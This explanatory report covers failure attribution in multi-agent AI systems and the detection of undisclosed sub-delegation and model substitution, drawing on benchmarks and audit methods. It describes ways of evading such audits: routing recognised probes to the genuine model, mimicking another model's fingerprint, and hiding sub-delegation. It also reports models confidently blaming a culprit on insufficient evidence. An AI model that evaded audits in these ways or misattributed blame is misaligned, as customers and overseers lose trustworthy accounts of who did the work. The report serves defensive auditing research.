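Since 2025, researchers have measured how often automated methods can find the agent at fault from records alone, without inspecting the agents themselves. They collect logs of failed agent runs, have experts mark the agent and the step at fault, and check how often a method gives the same answer. The best current methods name the right agent in about 70% of cases, but in most tests they find the exact step less than half the time. The logs in these tests come from inside a single system and contain far more than a hop record.

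### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failures by teams of agents trying to answer questions, often by searching the web or reading files. For 126 of the failures, a program had assembled a new team for the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five specialised agents.

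Each failure has one official culprit, the agent that made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue properly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and τ(i,t) is the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

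If several errors pass this test, the earliest one counts.

The labels are based on expert judgement, not on reruns. Three experts read the logs and sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours. They marked 15% to 30% of their answers as uncertain and settled those cases by discussion.

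Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models in three ways. A model could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. At best, the models identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of random guessing at 12% for agents and 4% for steps on the Magentic-One logs, and at 29% and 19% on the other logs, which are shorter.

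### Current methods and scores

Both the models and the methods have improved since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten earlier methods with newer models and compared them with a new method of the same name. The new method starts from the agent that produced the final result and works backwards, following handoffs between agents and any distinctive numbers, identifiers or phrases that recur, so it can only follow links that the log contains. It then gives a language model the steps it finds in detail, with a brief outline of the rest. It named the right agent in 69.6% of cases with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found the right step in 46.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash, the highest overall scores in the comparison.

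Much of the progress in naming agents seems to come from better models. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the whole log, it named the right agent in 65.8% of cases but found the right step in 28.3%. On the Magentic-One logs, the same approach named the right agent in 62% of cases and found the right step in 3%, or two logs out of 58. In a dispute, an answer that named the right agent but the wrong step would accuse the responsible company of a different mistake from the one that caused the failure. The model may have named the right agent in such cases because it had picked up which kinds of agent tend to fail.

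Luo and colleagues also supplied the correct answer to each question, as is common in these tests. In the glove order, this would mean telling the investigator that the hospital wanted 12 boxes, which may be the point in dispute. Liao and colleagues tested their method, EMFA, without the correct answers. EMFA identifies which steps used information from which others, then looks for errors that spread along those links and for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves up to four suspect steps, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

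With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, EMFA named the right agent in 74.1% of the Magentic-One logs and 66.7% of the others. It found the right step in 32.8% and 50.0%, respectively. Across all 184 logs, it got the agent right in about 69% and the step right in about 45%, close to CoLFA's scores when CoLFA was given the answers. EMFA did worse with three newer models, so its prompts may suit GPT-4o in particular.

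*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trained network instead of a language model as judge. It converts each step into a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning, and the network gives each step an error score. This takes about 0.6 seconds for one of the shorter logs. The network also adjusts each score for the step's position in the log. This can improve average accuracy if errors tend to occur at certain points, but a step's position is a poor reason to accuse a company, because the adjustment reflects where errors occurred in other runs.

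A larger successor, Who&When Pro, appeared in 2026. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, tested several systems on its 1,750 text-only logs from multi-agent systems. They left out its single-agent logs, on which they say methods already score close to the maximum. Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a set of longer logs with an average of 156 steps, and gave no correct answers for it. This table gives EMFA's scores on Who&When and the highest scores in the other three tests:

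| Test | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, correct answers supplied | 184 | 69.6% | 46.7% |
| Who&When, no correct answers (EMFA) | 184 | about 69% | about 45% |
| Who&When Pro | 1,750 | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| LongRCA, no correct answers | 1,140 | 54.2% | 23.6% |

The two scores in a row may come from different systems. On Who&When Pro, a small model that Su and colleagues trained together with its surrounding software was best at naming agents, and Qwen3.8-Max was best at finding steps. All five large models they tested on it did better on steps than on agents. This is odd, because each step normally belongs to one agent, so finding the step should also identify the agent. The 72.4% is therefore hard to compare with the other step scores.

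Errors in long logs are still hard to locate even when an answer only has to fall within five steps of the error. On LongRCA, the best method met that standard in only 36% of cases. A chain of companies could also produce long records if each agent takes many steps before passing the work on.

### Records with and without the agents' inputs

Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the full input it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the agent at fault from the log. To measure how much the missing inputs help, they built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from Magentic-One, Captain-Agent (which assembles a team for each task) and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent, but its planning and tool-using parts count as separate components.

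Software placed between these systems and their language models recorded every request and reply. The full record of a step contains the agent's complete input (including its instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the system added), its output, and the logs of any tools it used. Separate metadata describes the task, each agent's prompts and tools, and the design of the system.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of this record and measured the effect. In their main test, GPT-4o could look up individual steps as it needed them, and it knew the correct answer to the task:

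| Record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |

The reported gains from full records, 22% for agents and 76% for steps, are relative. Accuracy rose from 54% to 66% for agents and from 17% to 30% for steps, so the gains in percentage points are about the same, at 12 and 13.

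Even with the full record, GPT-4o named the wrong agent in about a third of cases and the wrong step in more than two-thirds. Without the correct answer, it named the right agent in 59.1% of cases and the right step in 26.1%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step with a changed input raised the original scores only slightly, to 66.7% for agents and 33.3% for steps. Su and colleagues report somewhat better results from newer systems. On the 219 failures they could use, the best scores were 70.8% for agents and 38.4% for steps, again from different systems.

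Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. GPT-4o found the exact step for 52% of errors late in a run, but only 8% of early ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrong assumption may not become visible until a later step fails. An ambiguous request at the start of a delegation chain, such as "12 of the usual gloves", could be hard to identify for the same reason.

Some of the apparent mistakes may reflect doubtful labels. Chen and colleagues' three annotators initially reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then talked until they agreed on every case, so the final labels don't show where they first differed. Researchers also define the decisive step differently. TraceElephant's labels can assign a failure to a checker that missed a mistake, whereas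 Who&When's would assign it to the agent that made the mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives labels from several expert perspectives for 289 logs.

### Detecting a failure without finding its origin

Zhu and Pu avoided doubtful labels by planting the faults themselves. In their benchmark, TelemetrySuffBench, a group of software components must update one record, such as a customer's order, and then check the result. A registry lists each record's reference.

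In a faulty run, one component chooses a reference that exists but belongs to the wrong record. Some steps later, another component looks up the reference, and a tool updates the wrong record without raising an error. The mistake becomes visible only when the final check fails. Similarly, when a clerk copies the wrong account number onto a payment form, the bank processes the payment correctly, and nobody notices until the intended recipient complains.

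The benchmark has 108 pairs of faulty runs and 96 runs without a fault. The two runs in a pair have the same task, the same wrong update and the same failed check, but the wrong choice happens in a different component. Zhu and Pu gave five language models six versions of each run's record. This table shows the range of scores across the models. The detection score, known as F1, falls if a model misses failures or raises false alarms:

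| Version of the record | What it contains | Detection score | Right origin step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | everything except the hidden labels | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | components, types of step, tool names and inputs, status, links between steps | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenTelemetry and OpenInference (two versions) | only fields that fit these monitoring standards | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
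| Content redacted | the full list of steps, with inputs, outputs and other contents blanked out | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Structural | step numbers, types, status and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

With the metadata and the two standard formats, about 98% or more of the answers pointed to the step where the tool updated the wrong record. That step had followed instructions from the earlier steps. This is like blaming C in the glove order for shipping the 120 boxes that B had ordered.

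In a second experiment, Zhu and Pu removed one kind of information at a time. Hiding only the decision content, mainly the reference a component had chosen, reduced step accuracy to zero for all five models. The models still had the tools' inputs and results, the registry and the final check. About 98% of their answers named the step that looked up the reference.

Part of this result follows from the design. Without the decision content, the two runs in a pair leave identical records, so no method can average better than 50% on them. The models scored below 50% because they almost always chose a later step instead of either possible origin.

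Other information mattered less, or mattered only to some models. Hiding the registry and the retrieved documents left step accuracy between 9% and 66%. Hiding the tools' inputs and the changes they made did not lower accuracy for four of the five models. A record with only the components' identities, their decisions, the registry and the result of the final check was enough for 86% to 100% accuracy. A short record can therefore be enough to find the origin, but even a long one may be useless for this if it leaves out the right decisions.

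Zhu and Pu repeated the test on a small scale with a different fault, in which a component accepts evidence that it should first have reconciled. GPT-5.6 Sol found 23 of 25 origins with the full record. Without the decision content, it still detected nearly all the failures but found none of their origins.

### Naming a culprit when the record fits two

When a record fits two possible culprits equally well, the right response is to name neither. Zhu and Pu tested whether the models would do this, using 72 pairs of runs with different origins. They removed information until the model received identical input for both runs in a pair, and they instructed the models to report insufficient evidence in such cases.

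When the identical records contained little information, no model named a culprit. When they were more detailed, the results varied widely. A stricter prompt told the models to eliminate other possible origins before answering. The last column shows how often each model wrongly reported insufficient evidence on other records that did identify the origin:

| Model | Named a culprit without enough evidence, standard prompt | Same, stricter prompt | Declined when the evidence was sufficient, standard → stricter prompt |
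|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |

The stricter prompt helped three of the models, but it also made them somewhat more likely to decline when they could have answered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a responsible agent every time, under these prompts and two others. On a new set of runs, the stricter prompt helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its effect may depend on the sample.

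The extra detail did not help distinguish the two suspects, but it seems to have made most of the models more willing to choose one. The same could happen in a real dispute if a company submitted a long log that lacked the decisive fact. Before relying on a model's accusation, the parties could test the model on records that fit two culprits and see how often it declines to choose. A single accuracy score is not enough to judge a model. GPT-5.6 Sol found 97.2% of origins from full records, yet under the standard prompt it named a culprit in 44.4% of the cases where the evidence was insufficient to identify one.

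### From one system's logs to an opaque chain

None of these tests used agents from different companies, so applying the results to an opaque hop requires interpretation. The closest condition in TraceElephant is probably the one without inputs or metadata. One agent's output is often the next agent's incoming message, so a list of outputs resembles the hop records of a whole chain after the companies have pooled them. Both lack the agents' prompts, memory and configuration.

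TraceElephant's outputs include tool logs and can include some of an agent's reasoning. A hop record would contain neither, so the scores of 54% and 17% may be too high for an opaque chain. But those scores come from GPT-4o, and newer models would probably do better.

The TelemetrySuffBench condition closest to an input-output record is probably the full record without decision content, but only if the wrong choice stays inside an agent. In the glove order, the wrong choice shows in B's message to C, which contains the word "cases". The hospital doesn't have that message, so, like the models in that condition, it can see that something went wrong but not the choice that caused it.

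TelemetrySuffBench is also limited because its faults are synthetic, and all but the 25 in the small repeat test come from one generator that always plants the same kind of mistake. Zhu and Pu also gave the five models 218 naturally occurring failures from TraceElephant. With the content visible, the models found the right step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases, far below most of their scores on planted faults. Zhu and Pu had shortened long requests to 3,000 characters, which may have made the task harder. With the content redacted, step accuracy was zero. So hiding the content also lowers accuracy on natural failures, but the high scores on planted faults with full records may not carry over to them.

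Who&When and TraceElephant appeared at peer-reviewed conferences. TelemetrySuffBench and the newest scores on Who&When and Who&When Pro come from preprints, which other researchers have had little time to check.

All these tests also make the task easier in one respect, because the right answer is always among the available names. The logs in Who&When and TraceElephant identify the agent at each step, and Zhu and Pu gave the models a list of every component. The hospital has no such list. If B never mentioned C, a method that used only the hospital's records could blame A or B but could not name C.

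## Can the record show that an agent passed the work on without saying so?

Suppose B forwards the hospital's request for "12 of the usual gloves" to D, another company's procurement agent, and copies D's reply back to A. This is undisclosed sub-delegation, in which an agent has another agent, or a person, do the work without telling the party that asked for it. The hospital's record contains the request and the reply, exactly as it would if B had done the work.

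That record is the same whether B works out the reply itself or copies it from D, so no analysis of it can show which happened. Any test of the record that flags B for copying when it did copy would also flag B when it didn't. Signatures don't help, because B can sign D's words with its own key, and the signature proves only that B sent them.

To find out whether B passed the work on, an investigator needs side information, meaning anything beyond the content of the disputed messages. This might be the time B took to reply, traces of the request at another company, or B's answers to other requests. D's log would show whether B sent it the work, but the hospital doesn't know to ask D.

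### Relay attacks

Security researchers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s. In an old puzzle, someone who cannot play chess takes on two grandmasters by post, with white in one game and black in the other. They copy each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so both grandmasters think they have a strong opponent.

The same trick works against systems that check identity. Thieves can open a car by relaying radio signals between the car and a key inside the owner's house. They don't need to break the key's encryption, because the real key supplies the right answers. *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, by Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, describes early frauds against a scheme in which people prove their identity by showing that they know a secret, without revealing it.

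One defence is to time the reply. In the method that Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, introduced, the checking device sends one random bit at a time and measures how long each answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives after time t, the distance d to whoever answered is at most

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. A microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to this limit, so the key or card must answer almost instantly for the limit to be useful.

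Agents reply far too slowly for this to work. If B takes two seconds to reply, the formula shows only that the answer came from within 300,000 kilometres, which includes everywhere on Earth. Even an exact distance would not show whether B passed the work to D, because both could be running in the same data centre.

Sub-delegation also differs from the car theft in that B forwards the work willingly, whereas the car key's owner doesn't know about the relay. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) calls an attack without the owner's knowledge mafia fraud, and one in which a dishonest device cooperates with an accomplice terrorist fraud. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) reports that Brands and Chaum left terrorist fraud as an open problem, and extends their protocol to prevent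 it. Roughly, under the extended protocol, a device cannot help an accomplice answer in time without giving away its own private key. This wouldn't stop B, which has plenty of time to fetch D's answer and sign it without sharing its key.

*Shedding Light* also lists several general defences against relaying, and finds that only isolation protects against all the frauds it considers. To isolate a device, the checker cuts it off from everyone else while it answers. The hospital could not do this to B, even if B's operator agreed, because a procurement agent has to contact suppliers.

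### Timing, planted data and leaks

Response times can still provide clues when the differences are large. If B usually answers in seconds but takes hours at night, people may be doing some of the work. If B stops responding whenever D has an outage, B may depend on D. But both failures could have a common cause, such as a cloud company that hosts both agents. B's operator can also hide most timing patterns by delaying every reply.

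The hospital could also plant something unique in a request, such as a link to a product sheet created for that order alone. If D opens the link, the hospital's web server will log a visit from D's network. A made-up product name could serve the same purpose if it later appears in another company's quote. Neither is likely to happen by chance. Still, this shows only where the data went, since B might use D's company to store files or scan links for viruses. If nobody opens the link, the hospital learns nothing, because B may have passed on the text without it. The hospital must also plant the data before the order that ends in a dispute.

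B's reply sometimes reveals D's involvement by accident. An error message may contain D's name, or an order number may follow D's format. A trace ID or a request for authorisation could also reveal another agent. These clues can be quite specific, but B's operator can remove or forge them.

Asking B which model it is doesn't work well. In Tian's tests (*Contagious Fingerprints*, 2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. With a suitable system prompt, every substitute model tested claimed to be the model it had replaced.

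### Fingerprinting the model

Language models leave patterns in their output that can help to identify them. Researchers mostly use these patterns to detect model substitution, in which a service answers with a different model from the one it advertises. The services usually suspected are resellers, also called relays or gateways, which offer access to many companies' models and can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit as a statistical test. The auditor collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the advertised model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

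A service may substitute only some of the time. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, model this as a mixture. P is the distribution of replies from the advertised model, R is the distribution from the substitute, and ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute. The service's replies then follow

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

If ε is 0, the service is honest. If ε is 1, every reply comes from the substitute.

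Their audit, IRIS, asks for short random strings, such as a series of digits or coin flips. Models' answers to such requests are biased in characteristic ways. In Tian's tests, for example, Gemma-3-27B answered "3" in 94% of new conversations when asked for a random digit. IRIS looks for *tells*, replies that would be unusual for the advertised model.

Suppose that a fraction q of the substitute's replies are tells and that the advertised model almost never produces one. Each question, or probe, then has a probability of εq of producing a tell. The chance of seeing at least one in m probes is

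1 − (1 − εq)^m

If every reply from the substitute is a tell (q = 1), the auditor needs about 3/ε probes to make this chance 95%. That is 60 probes if 5% of requests go to the substitute, but only 8 if 40% do. On 17 commercial models, IRIS needed close to this number. It took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 probes to reliably distinguish honest services from dishonest ones at shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, though IRIS used a slightly different measure of reliability.

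When the two models are alike, the advertised model also produces some apparent tells, so the auditor must detect a small increase in their number. The number of probes needed then rises faster, in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the share quadruples it. The version of IRIS intended for real audits also needs probes in proportion to 1/ε², in return for better control of false alarms. With 80 probes and a 30% share, it detected the substitution in 85% of tests and wrongly flagged honest services in 1.7%. These figures cover 218 of 272 pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related.

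The mixture model also limits what can be learned from a single disputed reply. If 5% of requests go to the substitute, no test of one reply can have a detection rate more than 5 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. An audit with many probes avoids this limit, but it measures how the service behaves during the audit, which may be months after the disputed order.

IRIS treats each request as equally likely to go to the substitute. B would be more likely to choose which requests to pass on based on their content, perhaps handling routine orders itself and sending unusual ones to D. Requests for random digits might then never reach D, however many the hospital sent.

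### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Another kind of audit uses obscure facts. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for questions that one model answers the same way every time but other models often answer differently. The answer can be wrong, as long as the model repeats it. Most models get common facts right, and no model is consistent about very obscure ones, so the useful questions are about moderately obscure facts.

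The audit has three steps:

1. Ask the advertised model for candidate facts with numerical answers, and keep those that it repeats under different settings.
2. Ask the kept questions again to measure how often the model disagrees with itself.
3. Ask the suspect service the same questions, and raise an alarm if it disagrees with the stored answers significantly more often than that.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 224 such questions and disagreed with itself on 1.3% of them. One reseller's version of the model disagreed on 43.8%.

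In tests on 16 models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense, such as replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest services or in another 28 with newer models, but with only 44 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 7%. An audit costs less than a dollar once the questions are ready.

Partial substitution was harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF caught 95% of cases only once the substitute handled 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

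Agents normally have a system prompt, which can change their answers enough to confuse an audit. Fang and colleagues tested five models under six configurations, most of which added a role such as customer support or medical triage. KBF raised no false alarms in 30 tests and caught all 60 substitutions, while IRIS raised 6 false alarms and caught 48. KBF's developers ran this comparison, so an independent one would be useful.

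Fang and colleagues also audited 28 commercial reseller services on six platforms. KBF flagged seven, six of which were offered as Claude models. The researchers say that finding the cause of the mismatches would require further evidence. A flag is a reason to investigate a reseller further, but it doesn't show that the reseller acted dishonestly.

### Identifying a model from its actions

Procurement agents may refuse to discuss obscure facts or produce random digits, so other researchers look at how an agent carries out a task. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) give coding agents three kinds of task. These test whether the agent checks its own changes, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a specification conflicts with the tests. Their method, LIDAR, compares the agent's sequence of actions with those from earlier runs by known models.

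LIDAR identified the right model from a list of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the software that ran the agent. This assumes that the true model is on the list. When the tests also included unlisted models, LIDAR correctly identified 71% to 76% of the listed ones and wrongly matched 12% to 15% of the unlisted ones to a model on the list.

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) instead asks an agent to copy awkward strings, some with invisible characters, into the input of a software tool. When a model produces malformed input, the tool rejects it and the model tries to repair it. The first error helps to distinguish families of models, and the sequence of repairs helps to distinguish models within a family. With 50 strings, the method identified the right model out of six in 96% of trials, even when the substitute models were instructed to pose as GPT-4o. With 10 strings, its accuracy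 was 92.8%. All six models are a few years old, and the test did not include unknown models.

The hospital could use neither method on B, because both require access that an opaque agent doesn't give. LIDAR requires the agent's software to run on the auditor's own machine, with only the model running elsewhere. AgentTrace requires the input to each tool and the resulting errors.

### Fingerprints that change with the conversation

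Most of these audits rely on a model's fingerprint staying the same from one conversation to the next. Tian found that it can change when a model takes over a conversation from another, because the new model imitates the style of the earlier replies. In these tests, a reseller used the advertised model for the first four turns and a substitute after that. A text classifier detected that 97% of DeepSeek's replies were not from Claude Sonnet 5.5 when DeepSeek handled the whole conversation, but only 72% when it took over from Sonnet. When the substitute was Claude Haiku 5.5, from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

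B could have the same effect on D by sending D the messages it had earlier sent to the hospital, along with the request. B could also rewrite D's answer in its own words, and a text classifier would then be examining B's writing.

Long conversations can also make an honest service look dishonest. After several turns, the digit Gemma gave most often when asked for a random one changed from 3 to 7. When Tian compared models' answers in long conversations with their answers in new ones, a random-number audit wrongly flagged Gemma in every session and Sonnet in 28%. Tian also showed that a simple classifier could recognise 98% of probes of several common kinds, including random-number questions. A dishonest reseller could send the recognised probes to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one.

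In Tian's solution, LINEUP, the auditor sends the full conversation to the official version of the advertised model several times, then ranks the suspect reply among the official ones by how typical it looks. With four official replies, a genuine reply has a one in five chance of ranking last, so a single last place proves little. But a service using the advertised model would rank last four times in a row only once in 625 tries. In tests on two commercial models, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutes after four turns and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine sessions.

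Partial substitution remained difficult to detect. In tests on open models, LINEUP caught about 79% of cases after eight turns when the substitute wrote half the replies, and about 36% when it wrote a quarter. The auditor also needs to know which model the service should be using, and must sample that model at about the same time and with the same settings. The hospital knows neither B's model nor its settings, because the Agent Card doesn't have to declare them.

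### A different model may not mean a different company

A fingerprint is evidence of which model answered. The hospital wants to know which company did the work, and the two can come apart:

| | B's usual model answers | Another model answers |
|---|---|---|
| B does the work | No alarm | Alarm, although B passed nothing on |
| D does the work | No alarm, although B passed the work on | Alarm |

If B and D use the same model, even a perfect model audit will miss the sub-delegation. This could be common, since many companies build their agents on a few popular models. If B's operator has switched to a newer model, the audit will flag B even though B still does all the work.

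Fingerprints can sometimes distinguish two companies that use the same model. When Zhang and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model, IRIS could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs because their numerical precision and low-level software differed. But the text classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to distinguish models from compressed versions of themselves did no better than guessing. Even a successful comparison wouldn't identify D unless the hospital already had samples of D's replies. A detected difference could also mean that B's operator had moved to a different hosting company.

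A provider can also create this problem for auditors deliberately. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose that a test catches 95% of vendors that secretly pass work on and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Whether an alarm is likely to be right also depends on how common the practice is. If p is the share of vendors that do it, the share of alarms that are correct is

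0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

For 1,000 vendors, this gives:

| Vendors that pass work on | Caught | Honest vendors flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20 (2%) | 19 | 49 | 28% |

If only 2% of vendors pass work on without saying so, just 28% of the test's alarms are correct. Testing the flagged vendors again would raise that share to 88%, but only if the errors in the two tests were independent. They might well not be, because if B's system prompt or a long conversation caused the first false alarm, it would probably cause a second.

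These assumptions also make sub-delegation look easier to detect than it is. The published detection rates are for changes of model, so a vendor whose sub-delegate uses the same model would usually go undetected.

### Two precedents

Clothing brands have a similar problem with factories that pass orders on to other workshops. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) examines more than 30,000 orders from a supply chain management company. Factories had subcontracted 36% of these orders without authorisation. They were more likely to do so if they had done it before or were under price pressure. A model using this kind of information was tested on orders outside the data used to build it, and it correctly predicted whether the factory had subcontracted more than 80% of the time. Always guessing "no" would have been right for 64% of all the orders.

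If agent vendors behaved like these factories, 91% of the alarms from the test in the previous example would be correct. That may not hold, since running an agent and running a garment factory have different economics. But the method may carry over. A hospital that knew B's prices, workload and past conduct would have side information that doesn't depend on B's writing style. It could use this to choose which vendors to audit, although a prediction would not prove that B had passed on a particular order.

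In the second case, people allegedly did work that a company attributed to AI. The company, Nate, claimed that its shopping app could complete purchases on online shops automatically. In April 2025, US federal prosecutors charged its founder with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million from investors by making such claims, while workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand and the actual automation rate was effectively zero. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a parallel civil case. An indictment does not establish guilt.

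If the allegations are correct, Nate's customers would have seen much the same thing as if the software had worked. They pressed a button and the goods arrived. An audit of language models would have been little use, because people were allegedly doing the software's work. The allegations concern staffing and automation rates inside the company, which a purchase receipt would not show.

### Hardware attestation

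B's operator could try to prove that B did the work. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer's hardware, designed to keep even the machine's owner from changing what runs inside. When a program starts there, the hardware computes the program's hash and signs it with a built-in key. A customer can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program the vendor declared. Cai and colleagues consider this process, called attestation, a promising way to prove which model a service uses, but it requires suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove that a model produced an answer without revealing the model, but are still very slow for large models.

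Attestation would show that the declared program was running, but not that it did the work itself, because a genuine copy of B could still call D. Preventing or detecting this would require a limited form of isolation, in which the attested program blocks or logs all calls to other agents but allows the orders that B must send to suppliers. The hardware would also have to sign each reply. Otherwise, B's operator could show the hospital an attested machine and send the hospital answers from somewhere else.

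### Duties to declare subcontractors

The law sometimes requires companies to disclose their subcontractors. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. If that authorisation is general rather than specific, the company must tell the customer about planned changes so that the customer can object. The new processor must accept the same data-protection obligations.

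An order for gloves may contain no personal data, in which case Article 28 would not apply. If the request included patients' names or treatment details, B would need the hospital's authorisation to pass that data to D for processing.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to the financial sector since January 2025, covers technology services even when they don't involve personal data. It requires contracts between financial firms and their technology suppliers to state whether a supplier may subcontract services that support critical or important functions, and on what conditions. A bank could use such a clause to control sub-delegation by an agent that handles payments, but a hospital would have to negotiate its own because the Act doesn't apply to hospitals.

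Companies that write such clauses for agents also need to define what counts as passing work on. B's operator probably rents its model from another company, so some of B's work already happens on someone else's computers. The hospital may accept that but object to D, which makes purchasing decisions. If the clause uses only the word "subcontractor", the two sides could end up arguing about which of these it covers.

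A list of approved subcontractors doesn't prove who handled a given order. B can leave D off the list without changing the messages to the hospital, or list D and do the work itself. But a duty to disclose makes secret sub-delegation a breach in itself, whoever is liable for D's mistakes. Article 28 also requires processors to allow audits by their customers. An auditor with access to B's accounts might find D's invoices, which would be much stronger evidence than a fingerprint.

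## Which causes leave no mark in the record, and can re-running the agents recover them?

The hop record doesn't show why B wrote "12 cases". One way to look for the cause is to run the agents again, with or without a change, and see whether the mistake comes back. Developers who control a whole system have had some success with this. The hospital would have trouble even starting, and some questions about a single failure remain unanswered after any number of reruns.

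### Five routes to "12 cases"

An agent's output depends on more than its input. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, describe one step of an agent's work with a short model. The agent receives an input x and looks up related context c in its memory m:

c = φ(x, m)

It then reasons from x and c to an intermediate result r, makes a plan, and selects an action u:

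u ~ π(plan, r, c)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from", because the selection can involve chance. The agent then updates its memory with what happened. A hop record contains x, but contains u only if the action was a message to the other party.

In the glove order, B's memory of an earlier order, a line in its system prompt, a page in C's catalogue or a guess by B's model could each have produced "12 cases". Random sampling could have decided the guess if the model gave "boxes" and "cases" similar probabilities. A fifth possible cause is a silent model update. Last month's model might have asked which unit the hospital meant, but its supplier may since have replaced it, under the same name, with one that fills in missing units itself.

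An agent's memory and the work it inherits can have large effects on its behavior. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which language models played a repeated game that tempts each player to stop cooperating. When the researchers replaced rounds in the models' history with invented records of cooperation, one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, though weaker models changed less. The paper also cites ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

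A model update may be hidden even from B's operator. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers may introduce a new or retrained version of a model without changing its name. OpenAI's interface can return a code, called the system fingerprint, that helps customers notice such changes, but they can use it later only if they store it. Researchers have the same problem when they try to repeat one another's studies. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that they report the model version, its configuration and the date, and archive the raw outputs.

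### Agents that make the same mistake

The hospital might test B's reading by asking another agent, E, what "12 of the usual gloves" means. If E also answers "12 cases", B's order looks more reasonable, but the agreement is weaker evidence if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose "boxes" and "cases" are equally likely to be right, and each agent picks the right unit 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time. If E makes exactly the same mistakes as B, its agreement adds no information and the figure stays at 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 86%.

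B and E might err together because they run on the same base model, or because both read C's catalogue. Such a common cause is a confounder, like the overloaded machine shared by Prices and Stock. B and C could have one too. If they share a model that tends to read a bare "12" as cases, C might have shipped cases even if B had passed on the hospital's words unchanged. B's word would still seem to have caused the shipment, because in the record B writes "cases" and C then ships cases.

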